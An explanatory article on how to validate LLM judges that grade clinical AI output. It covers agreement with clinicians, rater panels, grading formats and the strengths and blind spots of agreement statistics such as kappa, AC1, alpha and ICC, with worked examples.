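# Validating LLM judges in healthcare: agreement with clinicians, bias tests, robustness and reporting

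## What an LLM judge does in healthcare and why it needs its own validation

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of another AI system. In healthcare, that output may be a summary of a patient's record, an answer to a patient's question or a suggested diagnosis. The practice, usually called "LLM-as-a-judge" by researchers, came into use because both older ways of checking clinical text have serious limits. Clinicians can read and score every output, but their time is scarce and expensive. Automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which measures how much wording a text shares with a reference text, cost almost nothing, but a summary that shares most of its words with a good one can still give the wrong dose. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 studies that used LLM judges on clinical tasks: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the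 first two months of 2026.

The judge is a language model, so it can make the same kinds of mistakes as the system it grades. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) treats the judge as part of the measuring apparatus, to be validated against physicians before anyone uses it to compare medical models at scale. Many teams skip this validation. No human expert took part in 13 of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*.

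### From a discharge summary to a decision

A discharge summary is written at the end of a hospital stay for the clinician who takes over the patient's care. Yuan, Rui and colleagues (2025) built LCDS, a system that drafts these summaries from hospital records, and used an LLM judge to test whether it worked. Three systems wrote summaries for 150 records, ten from each of 15 departments. The first was GPT-4o prompted to reason step by step. The second was GPT-4o inside LCDS, which narrows the input to the relevant parts of the record and adds rules for each field of the summary. The third was EMRLLM, a much smaller model that the team had fine-tuned for the task, also inside LCDS.

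The judge was DeepSeek-R1. Its prompt contained a 100-point rubric, with 40 points for accuracy (the patient's identity, the dates, the diagnosis), 35 for completeness (required sections, test results, medication advice), 15 for professional style and 10 for practical usefulness, such as stating which day to change a dressing. The model was instructed to compare each draft with a physician's summary for the same patient and to return a total and four sub-scores in a fixed format. Medical experts also scored the drafts.

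| System that wrote the summary | Score from DeepSeek-R1 | Score from medical experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 24.68 | 31.41 |
| GPT-4o inside LCDS | 54.81 | 52.57 |
| EMRLLM inside LCDS | 75.26 | 79.45 |

Yuan and colleagues concluded that LCDS improves the summaries and that fine-tuning improves them further. A hospital using the middle column to choose among the three options would pick LCDS with fine-tuning.

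The experts ranked the systems in the same order, which is encouraging but weak evidence for the judge, because DeepSeek-R1 could overrate half the summaries and underrate the other half and still produce these three totals. The experts also worked from a different manual, which split the points 30, 30, 25 and 15 and set deductions for particular errors, including 15 points for confusing a benign finding with a malignant one. The judge's prompt has no such deductions, so the weight of that error was left to the model.

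### What the judge receives

In this example, the physician's own summary served as the answer key. This makes grading easier, but it also builds the physician's omissions into the grading. If the summary leaves out a drug allergy, a draft that includes it gets no credit for it.

Some judges receive only the question, the output and the rubric, without an answer key, and rely on their training for everything else. Such a judge can detect an implausible treatment or a muddled paragraph, but it has no way to identify an invented potassium result, because the result can look normal.

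A judge needs the patient's record to catch invented claims. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave their judges what the physician raters had: the original notes, the generated summary and a nine-attribute rubric called PDSQI-9. For a second task, on lists of a patient's active problems, they added an expert-written list of the correct diagnoses. *VeriFact* (2025) splits a text into single claims, retrieves related facts from the record, and has the judge label each claim as supported, not supported or not addressed. Under the stricter prompt in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a claim counts as supported only if every meaningful detail appears in the supplied evidence, no matter how medically plausible the claim is.

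The patient record is also an imperfect reference for checking statements. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Authority* that VeriFact often labelled clinicians' statements as unsupported because the clinicians knew things the record lacked. The record also doesn't show which of its thousands of facts matter, so Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) had senior physicians pick three key facts for each patient in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. The judges then only had to answer whether the summary contained each fact.

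Changing only the information given to an LLM judge can change its scores. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded an emergency triage tool on 12 dimensions. The mean score was 3.71 when the judge had no reference and 4.00 when it also had two clinician-generated outputs for comparison. Scores from the two set-ups are therefore not comparable.

### Three grading formats and how each fails

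The LCDS judge used pointwise grading, which means it scored one output at a time on a scale. The MedJUDGE review (Li and colleagues) found this format in 42 of its 49 studies. In pairwise grading, the judge receives two outputs and picks the better one. In pass-or-fail grading, it flags whether a defined fault is present. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the three formats fail in different ways.

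A pointwise judge can give scores that are too high or too low overall. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five LLM judges and six Rwandan clinicians grade answers to questions from community health workers. Overall, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored far more generously than the clinicians and GPT-5 far more harshly. Being generous to every system by the same amount does not change their ranking, but it may lift an unfit system above a fixed pass mark.

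Pairwise grading avoids the problem of scores that are too high or too low overall, but it doesn't measure whether either answer is good enough, so the better of two dangerous summaries still wins. Its typical failure is picking the wrong winner, which leads to choosing the wrong model. It also gets expensive because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates. For example, comparing 18 models takes 153 pairs for every test question.

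Pass-or-fail grading is the closest of the three to a safety check. The judge may miss a harmful error, or it may raise so many false alarms that clinicians stop paying attention to it. A report has to give both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, because a judge could avoid missing any errors by flagging every output.

### What people use the scores for

Most published judges rank models. Li and colleagues classified 37 of the studies in the MedJUDGE review as evaluation and benchmarking. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's HealthBench, the main judge made 163,338 judgments on answers from 18 models, more than any panel of physicians would take on. Pakull and colleagues say that clinicians, developers and the hospital bodies that select models may consult such scores.

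A developer can also use a judge to compare a new version with the old one before deciding which to release. Grolleau and colleagues used a ten-model panel to check GPT-4o's discharge summaries for key facts. By the panel's assessment, the summaries included 48% of those facts when GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt and 65% when it worked through the notes in several steps.

After release, the same judge may monitor the product. Williams and colleagues explain that monitoring is needed because a model's output varies from one run to the next, so a safe answer today does not guarantee a safe one later. Monitoring is harder than benchmarking in that there is often no physician's version to compare the output with, because the product exists to spare the physician the writing.

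In the uses described so far, people act on the judge's scores, but a judge can also block an output directly before it reaches anyone. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a medical interview system in which a "guardrail agent" screens every message for individualized medical advice before the patient receives it. The agent rewrites messages that contain such advice, with at most three attempts per turn to limit the patient's wait. *CareGuardAI* (2026) releases an answer only if it scores 2 or lower on both a safety-risk scale and a hallucination-risk scale. In a test on 200 questions, a stripped-down version that never revised its answers blocked 61% of them, while the full pipeline blocked 0.5%. Both numbers come from the pipeline's own risk scores, so they show how often answers met the threshold, but only an outside check can establish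 whether those answers were safe.

Finally, a judge's scores can serve as the reward for training another model, as in 3 of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review. Errors spread further here than in the judge's other uses, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. In the remaining 9 studies, the judge was one component in a system of several cooperating models.

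These uses put different demands on the judge. Noise in single verdicts matters less when ranking models, because it averages out over thousands of items, than when blocking messages, where every verdict decides what one patient reads. Evidence that a judge ranks models well is therefore weak evidence that it is fit to screen messages to patients.

### Why judges are attractive

LLM judges are appealing mostly for their price and speed. In the Rwandan study, clinicians earned $9.17 for each response they graded. Claude-4.1-Opus, the most expensive of the five judges, cost about $0.12 per response, roughly one seventy-fifth as much. Croxford and colleagues' best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents to evaluate each summary of a US patient's earlier visits, while physicians took around 10 minutes.

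Checking facts one by one is even slower for people. For VeriFact, three clinicians annotated 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Genovese and colleagues put the total at 1,618 hours, or about seven minutes of clinician time per statement. Having clinicians write the criteria is also expensive. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), which tests a rubric-based method for checking clinical documentation tools, puts the cost of a rubric for a single case at $29.50 when a clinician writes it and $0.02 when OpenAI's o3 model does.

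The headline prices leave out repeated runs and, more importantly, the human work that has to come first. The agreement with physicians that Croxford and colleagues report for o3-mini comes from the median of seven runs. At their rates, seven runs cost about 35 cents, which is still cheap, and take about two and a half minutes if run one after another. *JHealthBench-L* cost $60 in commercial AI services, and writing and reviewing its 80 physician-made cases took about 860,000 yen and 80 physician-hours. Clinicians have to do this kind of work before a judge's grades are useful, so a judge saves money only if it then grades many outputs.

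### Validity and reliability

An LLM judge's grades can be invalid or unreliable. In measurement theory, a measurement is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture, and reliable if repeating it gives the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies both terms to LLM judges and lists several kinds of evidence for validity. For a judge of discharge summaries, that evidence might include a rubric that covers everything that makes a summary good (content validity), scores that rise and fall with clinicians' scores (convergent validity), and low scores that predict problems such as more medication mix-ups after discharge (predictive validity). Gathering this evidence requires first defining "quality", and *LLJ Cards* (2026) accordingly ties validity to how well a score can be interpreted against a concept defined beforehand.

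Reliability is much easier to test than validity because it takes only a second run, but a reliable judge isn't necessarily valid. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is perfectly consistent but useless.

A judge can give the same score on every repeat and still miss a clinical error. One AI-written summary in the study by Grolleau and colleagues described a patient as starting the blood thinner apixaban, when the patient had in fact switched to it from another one, fondaparinux. The mistake hides the earlier treatment and the reason for the change. The study's panel of judges caught it, but a judge that responds mainly to clear prose could give both the correct summary and the faulty one 88 out of 100 every time.

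Chen and colleagues turn this into a pair of measurements. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text x, and T(x) the same text after an edit. Then

- S is the probability that J(T(x)) = J(x) when the edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged, such as a change of layout;
- R is the probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x) when the edit changes the correct verdict.

A good judge scores high on both S, its steadiness under harmless edits, and R, its sensitivity to harmful ones. A judge that never changes its verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both average 0.5, so the two numbers have to be reported separately. A high S also puts no lower limit on R, so consistency testing cannot establish sensitivity. Seven judges were tested on scientific claims, some of them edited to go further than the evidence allowed. With thresholds set so that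 the judges were about equally steady, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, meaning that they reacted to fewer than a third of the harmful edits. These figures may not carry over to patient records, but the gap is wide enough to make the test worth running there.

The Rwandan study shows the same pattern in clinical material. Williams and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Each judge's agreement with itself across three runs averaged 0.90, while agreement between one judge and one clinician averaged 0.22. Clinicians agreed with one another at only 0.32, so the difficulty of the task explains part of the shortfall, but a judge's consistency did not indicate how far it was from the clinicians. On one of the eleven criteria, the potential for demographic bias, virtually every judge gave a perfect score to every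 response, so a repeat-run test would have shown near-perfect consistency even though local clinicians had found bias in some of the responses.

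## Clinicians as the reference standard

An LLM judge can pass or fail validation depending on which clinician it is compared with. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four judges with individual clinicians on 50 responses. The stricter clinician accepted 52% of the responses as appropriate, and the more lenient one accepted 70%. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, by 14 points.

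### Who rates, and under what conditions

In the 49 studies covered by Li and colleagues' MedJUDGE review, raters ranged from specialists with 10 to 30 years of experience to graduate students. Six of the studies did not report their raters' credentials.

Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) matched raters to tasks by field in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*. OMNI has ten items for grading health-related AI output, including accuracy, safety and empathy. Oncologists used it to grade letters from an oncologist to a family doctor, and pharmacists graded answers to pharmacy questions. All 15 raters had trained in Australia, and in their comments they sometimes faulted outputs for departing from local guidelines. Raters from another health system might have graded the same outputs differently.

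Raters also need instructions. OMNI tells them to picture what an expert would have written, start at "strongly disagree" and move up only if the output has no fault that rules out the higher grade. The most serious fault sets the grade, so an output with one dangerous dose is graded down even if its nine other doses are correct. Thirteen of the 15 raters found an introductory meeting with worked examples helpful. Such guidance is far from universal, and Yang and colleagues (2026) concluded from their review that human evaluation of healthcare LLMs is still too poorly standardized.

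Raters should not know which system wrote an output, what the judge decided or what their colleagues said. There is little direct evidence on how hiding the source affects ratings. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) found that five physicians gave LLM answers a median rating of 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew the source. However, in the open stage the physicians had run the queries themselves, while in the blinded stage they received other people's answers to different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of blinding. Blinding takes little effort, and this study is not a good reason to drop it.

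The clinicians and the LLM judge should also work from the same material. If only the clinicians can open the patient's record, the judge may disagree with them just because it lacks a lab result. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave its LLM judges the same questions and pairs of answers as the specialists, with the same blinding and random order.

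The reference standard also depends on what clinicians are asked to judge. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 736 clinicians chose between pairs of answers and also scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B ranked first on preference, but 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings were failures. Llama 3.3 70B ranked second to last on preference, with a failure rate of 6.8%. These results show that a judge could match clinicians' preferences and still miss what the same clinicians consider harmful. They don't rank the models by safety, because the models answered different mixes of questions.

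### Writing the answer, rating the output or reviewing the verdict

Li and colleagues describe three ways to involve experts. Clinicians can write the standard in advance, such as a model answer or a list of facts that a summary must contain. They can also rate the same outputs as the judge. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge for Evaluating Perioperative Patient Questions* used this method, with physicians and the judge sorting answers into the same four categories. Finally, clinicians can read some of the judge's verdicts afterwards and say whether they accept them.

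Having clinicians review the judge's verdicts afterwards is the weakest of these designs because it invites anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first judgment one sees. A clinician who has just read "no safety concerns, 5 out of 5" starts from that score and looks for reasons to overturn it. To find an error the judge missed, the clinician has to recheck the whole output, and a sensible-looking verdict gives little reason to do so. Acceptance is also a looser test than agreement, since a reviewer may accept either a 3 or a 4 for the same summary.

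The evidence for anchoring comes from diagnosis rather than grading. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a randomized experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, even when the AI gave visual explanations. They also cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained errors. LLM judges often explain their verdicts too, so the same risk probably applies to grading. A simple remedy is to have clinicians record their own grade before they see the judge's.

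Li and colleagues call a reference created by experts the strongest form of validation because it provides an independent anchor, whereas rating and reviewing don't separate the judge's reliability from the difficulty of the task. If a judge and a clinician disagree about a hard case, the judge may be unreliable or the case may just be hard. Clinicians who write the answer in advance also can't be swayed by fluent AI prose, because they haven't read it yet.

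The claim is too general. A model answer alone doesn't test the judge, because no clinician would notice if the judge wrongly decided that a draft matched it. Direct rating can also account for task difficulty if at least two clinicians rate each output. Their agreement with one another should also fall on hard cases, and the team can use it as a human baseline for the judge. A single model answer provides no such baseline. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* points out that many clinical decisions have no single correct recommendation, so relying on one model answer may also lead the judge to penalize good alternatives.

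Writing the standard in advance therefore works best for checkable facts, such as whether a summary includes a new diagnosis. For safety, tone or treatment choice, independent ratings from several clinicians are stronger evidence.

### Does disagreement among clinicians excuse the judge?

Some people object to any clinician reference because clinicians disagree with one another. They argue that clinicians therefore cannot be a gold standard, so a judge that differs from them is not necessarily wrong.

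Clinicians disagree with one another, and how often depends on the task. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians were divided on 22.5% of cases. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians' agreement was 77% on one set of cases and 88% on another. With OMNI, two raters chose the same option 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the scenario. Much of the disagreement was over strength, such as "agree" against "strongly agree", and merging those grades raised agreement to between 59.3% and 79.6%. In the remaining 20% to 41% of comparisons, the raters differed on whether the output was acceptable or whether the item applied.

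Clinicians' disagreement is a good reason not to treat one clinician's rating as the truth, but it doesn't rule out using clinicians as a standard. Physicians were not divided on 77.5% of HealthBench cases. A unanimous panel can still be wrong, but if a judge often contradicts unanimous panels, disagreement among clinicians cannot explain why.

The conclusion that the judge "need not be wrong" is fair for a single disputed item, but much less so for a pattern of disagreement. If ordinary variation among clinicians explained a judge's deviations, they should fall on both the lenient and the strict side. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, GPT-5.5 was too lenient on 16 responses and too strict on 1. Grok, the most balanced of the four judges, was too lenient on 10 and too strict on 4. The sample was small and the authors call the comparison exploratory, but none of the judges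 was clearly stricter than either clinician.

In *Physicians and artificial intelligence diverge in evaluating large language models on real clinical cases* (2026), Shi, Li, Yang and colleagues also report a gap between physicians and AI. The gap alone doesn't establish who is right, so someone has to review the disputed cases.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, as when a tired clinician misses a wrong dose that they would otherwise have flagged. A team can detect this by showing a clinician the same output twice without telling them, and can reduce it with training, shorter sessions and a second reader. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, physicians were correct on 73.3% of the 30 questions that one physician handled alone. On 60 other questions, where two physicians answered and an adjudicator settled their differences, accuracy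 was 91.7%. The questions differed and the samples were small, so the second reader may not account for the whole gap.

Other disagreement comes from the rubric. When oncologists graded letters with OMNI, they marked the item on references "not applicable" in more than half of their ratings and graded it in the rest. This suggests that they disagreed about whether such a letter needs references. The team has to rewrite the item, for instance by stating which documents need references, and then collect new ratings, because more careful reading wouldn't have resolved the disagreement.

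The remaining disagreement is legitimate. Two clinicians may read the rubric the same way, know the same facts and still weigh the risks differently. Elhassan and colleagues note that experts often agree least on the cases that matter most for safety. Training raters until they all agree would remove this information, so the team should keep the spread of opinion. If clinicians disagree because they made different assumptions about a fact missing from the case, the team should supply that fact where it can.

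Asking raters for their reasons helps identify which kind of disagreement they have, since scores alone don't show this. The OMNI raters left 4,010 comments alongside their 9,600 ratings.

### Four clinicians, two against two

Suppose a patient takes a blood thinner to prevent strokes and stops after a bleeding ulcer. Six days after doctors treat the ulcer, the patient asks when to restart, and an AI system answers "tomorrow". Four clinicians rate the statement "this answer is safe" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Two give it a 4 because every day without the drug carries a risk of stroke. The other two would wait another week because the ulcer could bleed again, so they give it a 2.

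If four clinicians split evenly on whether an answer is safe, a majority vote ends in a tie. A judge that flags the answer is then correct if the team counts ties as unsafe, but has raised a false alarm if the team counts them as safe. A fifth clinician would break the tie, but the result would then depend on who was available.

If four clinicians give grades of 2, 2, 4 and 4, the median is 3, or "agree", a grade none of them gave. Four grades of 3 would have the same median, so the median alone doesn't show whether the clinicians disagreed.

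Li and colleagues prefer structured discussion to majority voting, modelled on the meetings where cancer specialists from different fields plan a patient's treatment. Discussion helps if two of the clinicians missed something, such as a note that the ulcer was unlikely to bleed again. But clinicians may also defer to a senior colleague. Bokov and colleagues cite observational research on cancer teams to argue that deliberation does not guarantee a correct decision. Clinicians should therefore submit their ratings before the discussion, and the team should keep those ratings.

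If the clinicians still disagree, Li and colleagues advise reporting the uncertainty instead of forcing a consensus. The reference might then be that half of the clinicians consider the answer safe, and a judge that outputs a probability can be compared directly with that proportion. But a hospital that wants to block unsafe answers still has to choose a threshold, such as blocking an answer when at least a quarter of clinicians object.

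If a team analyses only evenly split items, any judge will appear to beat the human baseline, even one that answers at random. When four clinicians split two against two, the judge agrees with two of the four (50%) whichever answer it gives, but only two of the six possible pairs of clinicians agree with each other (33%).

### How many clinicians

Most panels are small. In the MedJUDGE review, 21 of the 49 studies used one to four experts, 10 used five to 19, and only 5 used 20 or more. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a single physician checked an LLM evaluator of diagnoses on 200 cases and found 96.5% agreement. Most disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis should be. This is a good result, but we can't know how often a second physician would have agreed with the first.

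The number of raters needed depends on what they are rating. In *CDTD-Agent*, 30 senior clinicians rated six sets of recommendations for one diabetes patient on eight dimensions. The reliability of a single rater, measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC), ranged from 0.045 to 0.771. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates that averaging three raters' scores would give a reliability of about 0.91 on the most reliable dimension and 0.12 on the least reliable. Averaging all 30 would raise the latter to only about 0.59. When reliability is that low, either the question is unclear or the outputs barely differ on it, and recruiting more clinicians is a poor way to fix either problem.

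Li and colleagues suggest adding raters until each new one changes the agreement statistic very little, for example by less than 0.05, rather than using a fixed panel size. This is better than stopping at three out of habit, but the rule gets easier to satisfy as the panel grows, whether or not the raters agree. For example, if the statistic is average pairwise agreement and a tenth rater agrees with the other nine 0.20 less than they agree among themselves, the average falls by only 0.04, which is small enough to meet the rule. The rule can also stop a small panel too early because the fourth rater happens to resemble the first three. Recalculating the statistic with the raters in many random orders would reduce the effect of chance.

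A stable agreement statistic does not show whether clinicians outside the panel would agree. Ten colleagues from one hospital may agree closely because they follow the same local protocol. Li and colleagues therefore call for using subspecialists from several institutions and repeating the validation at other sites when a judge's output could directly affect patient care.

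## Agreement statistics and what each one hides

After clinicians and an LLM judge have graded the same outputs, a team has to measure how well their grades match. Every agreement statistic ignores some kinds of disagreement. The same data can give 0.9 on one statistic and 0 on another, so a report that includes only one can mislead even if the number is correct.

### Pass-or-fail verdicts

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of outputs that get the same verdict from the judge and the clinicians. It is easy to understand and worth reporting, but when most outputs are acceptable, it mainly reflects how many are acceptable. Suppose clinicians call 10 of 100 discharge summaries unsafe and the judge calls all 100 safe. They agree on 90 summaries, so percent agreement is 90%. But the judge is useless as a safety check because its sensitivity, the share of unsafe outputs it flags,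 is 0 out of 10.

Chance-corrected statistics remove the agreement that the raters' overall habits would produce anyway. Several of them have the form

(A − E) / (1 − E),

where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how they estimate E. Cohen's kappa multiplies the two raters' own rates for each category and adds up the products. In the example, that is 0.90 × 1.00 for "safe" plus 0.10 × 0 for "unsafe", so E is 0.90 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0. The judge agrees with the clinicians no more than its habit of always answering "safe" would predict.

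Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different E. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of hip and knee scans, gives E as the sum of q(1 − q) over all categories, divided by one less than the number of categories, where q is the average share of ratings in a category. Here q is 0.05 for "unsafe" and 0.95 for "safe", so E is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

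Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), where expected disagreement is calculated by pooling everyone's ratings and pairing them at random. It can handle any number of raters, missing ratings and several types of scale.

Macro F1, a statistic from machine learning, is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. A category's F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of outputs that both the judge and the clinicians put in the category, FP is the number that only the judge put there, and FN is the number that only the clinicians put there.

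The next table adds two other judges to the example. All three agree with the clinicians on 90% of the summaries.

| What the judge flags | Sensitivity | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| 5 of the 10 unsafe summaries and 5 safe ones | 50% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| All 10 unsafe summaries and 10 safe ones | 100% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

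AC1 falls slightly as the judge catches more unsafe summaries, so a team that chose its judge by AC1 would pick the one that flags nothing. Kappa, alpha and macro F1 rank the three judges sensibly, but none distinguishes a missed unsafe summary from a false alarm. If the clinicians had flagged 20 summaries and the judge only 10 of those, kappa would still be 0.62 and macro F1 still 0.80, although the judge would miss half of the unsafe summaries. For a safety check, only sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, reported together, separate the two kinds of error.

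### The kappa paradox

When one category is rare, kappa can be very low even though raters agree on almost everything. Statisticians developed AC1 because of this problem, known as the kappa paradox. In one case in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, all the agreement falls in one category, and kappa is negative while AC1 stays close to the raw agreement.

*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026), an audit of health benchmarks, contains a real example. GPT-5.2 labeled health questions by risk, topic and intent, and two physicians judged whether a sample of the labels was reasonable. Both physicians accepted the label for about 94% to 95% of the questions, depending on the type of label, but kappa between them was only 0.00 to 0.18. Rajkomar and colleagues attribute the low values to the kappa paradox and conclude that the physicians genuinely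 agreed.

That is only partly convincing. The physicians clearly thought most of the labels were fine. But only 4 of their 128 ratings of the risk labels were below "reasonable", and the two physicians never both gave a low rating on the same question. The data therefore contain no evidence that two physicians would recognise the same bad label, and a kappa near zero describes that accurately. An LLM judge and a clinician would produce the same pattern on any set of outputs with very few faults.

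A low kappa can also reflect a real difference between raters. In the same audit, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 agreed on 92.8% of 4,967 questions about whether the user needed to clarify something, but their kappa was only 0.17. A further test showed that the two models used this label at clearly different rates.

Kappa also depends on how common the fault is. A judge that catches 80% of unsafe summaries and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones has a kappa of 0.70 if half of the test set is unsafe, but 0.39 if 5% is unsafe. The judge's error rates are the same in both cases, so kappas from studies with different shares of unsafe outputs are not comparable. *Degenerative findings in lumbar spine MRI* notes a second paradox, that kappa can be higher when raters use the categories at different rates. In the table above, the judge that flags 20 summaries has a higher kappa than the one that flags 10,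 even though the clinicians also flagged 10.

The best remedy is to include enough unsafe outputs in the test set and report all four counts: unsafe outputs flagged and missed, and safe outputs flagged and passed. Readers can then calculate any statistic they prefer.

### Scores on a scale

Judges that grade pointwise usually give a score on a scale such as 1 to 5, and a score can be nearly right. Suppose a clinician gives four summaries the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the clinician but scores each one point too high.

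| Statistic | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Share of identical scores | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | Share of scores at most one point apart | 100% |
| Mean absolute error | Average gap, ignoring its direction | 1 point |
| Cohen's kappa, plain | (A − E) / (1 − E) | −0.23 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic-weighted | 1 − (average squared gap / average squared gap expected by chance) | 0.71 |
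| Gwet's AC2, quadratic-weighted | AC1 with partial credit for near misses | 0.77 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, numerical | 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement) | 0.71 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | Correlation between the two sets of ranks | 1.00 |

Agreement within one point is easy to reach. Two raters who picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would land within one point of each other 52% of the time, and a judge that always answered 4 would be within one point of every clinician score of 3, 4 or 5. The measure is useful alongside exact agreement because it shows whether the misses are small. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a non-medical study, a judge matched the experts' combined score exactly on 66.7% of 135 examples and came within one level on 98.5%, with a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.84.

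Quadratically weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point one. Plain kappa penalises both equally, so the weighted form is better for ordered grades. But weighted kappa adds no extra penalty when a disagreement crosses a pass mark. If a hospital accepts summaries that score 4 or more, a judge that gives a 4 where the clinician gave a 3 has approved a summary that the clinician rejected, and weighted kappa applies only the small penalty for a one-point disagreement.

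Mean absolute error is in the units of the scale, so clinicians can interpret it directly. But it can look small when most scores are alike. If 90 of 100 summaries deserve a 5 and the other 10 deserve a 1, a judge that gives everything a 5 has an average error of only 0.4 points, although it is wrong by four points on every bad summary. It also doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too harsh, so a report should include the average of the judge's score minus the clinicians' score, with its sign.

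Rank correlation measures only how closely two raters agree on the order of outputs. Spearman's coefficient is the correlation between their ranks. Kendall's tau-b is calculated from pairs of outputs and equals (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)), where N is the total number of pairs, C is the number that both raters put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers that the first and second raters scored as ties. Both statistics are useful for ranking outputs or models, but they don't detect a judge that scores every output too high by the same amount.

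Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, has the same weakness. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 LLM judges with human annotators. Thirty-six of them reached a correlation of 0.80, but only 27 also had a kappa close to the annotators' agreement with one another.

### Which intraclass correlation?

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. There are several forms, and they can give very different values for the same scores. The common ones use three quantities from a two-way analysis of variance: B, the variation between outputs; R, the variation between raters; and W, the variation left over, each as a mean square. With n outputs and k raters:

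- the single-rating consistency ICC is (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W);
- the single-rating absolute-agreement ICC is (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W + k(R − W)/n);
- the average-rating consistency ICC is (B − W) / B.

For the four summaries above, B is 3.33 and R is 2. W is 0 because the gap between the judge and the clinician never varies. The consistency ICC is 3.33 / 3.33 = 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 3.33 / (3.33 + 2 × 2/4), or about 0.77. A constant gap between raters lowers the absolute-agreement ICC but not the consistency ICC, so the absolute form is needed when a judge's scores will be compared with a fixed pass mark.

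The best-known validation of a judge on patient summaries, by Croxford and colleagues, used a consistency ICC, which ignores a constant difference between raters. GPT-4o and the open model Mixtral 8×22B, both prompted without worked examples, each reached 0.73. But the median difference between GPT-4o's scores and the physicians' was 0 points, while Mixtral typically scored a full point higher than the physicians. Krippendorff's alpha, which counts that difference, was 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for Mixtral.

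The average-rating ICC measures how reliable the result would be if a team averaged the raters' scores. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so this value is higher than the single-rating one whenever the raters agree better than chance but imperfectly. For two raters, dividing an average-rating consistency ICC by 2 minus itself gives the single-rating equivalent. Croxford and colleagues reported an average-rating ICC of 0.818 for OpenAI's o3-mini, treating the physicians' median as one rater and the judge's median as the other. The single-rating equivalent is 0.818 / 1.182, or about 0.69. The higher value would be relevant if the hospital planned to average the judge's scores with those of a physician panel, but the judge is meant to work without the panel.

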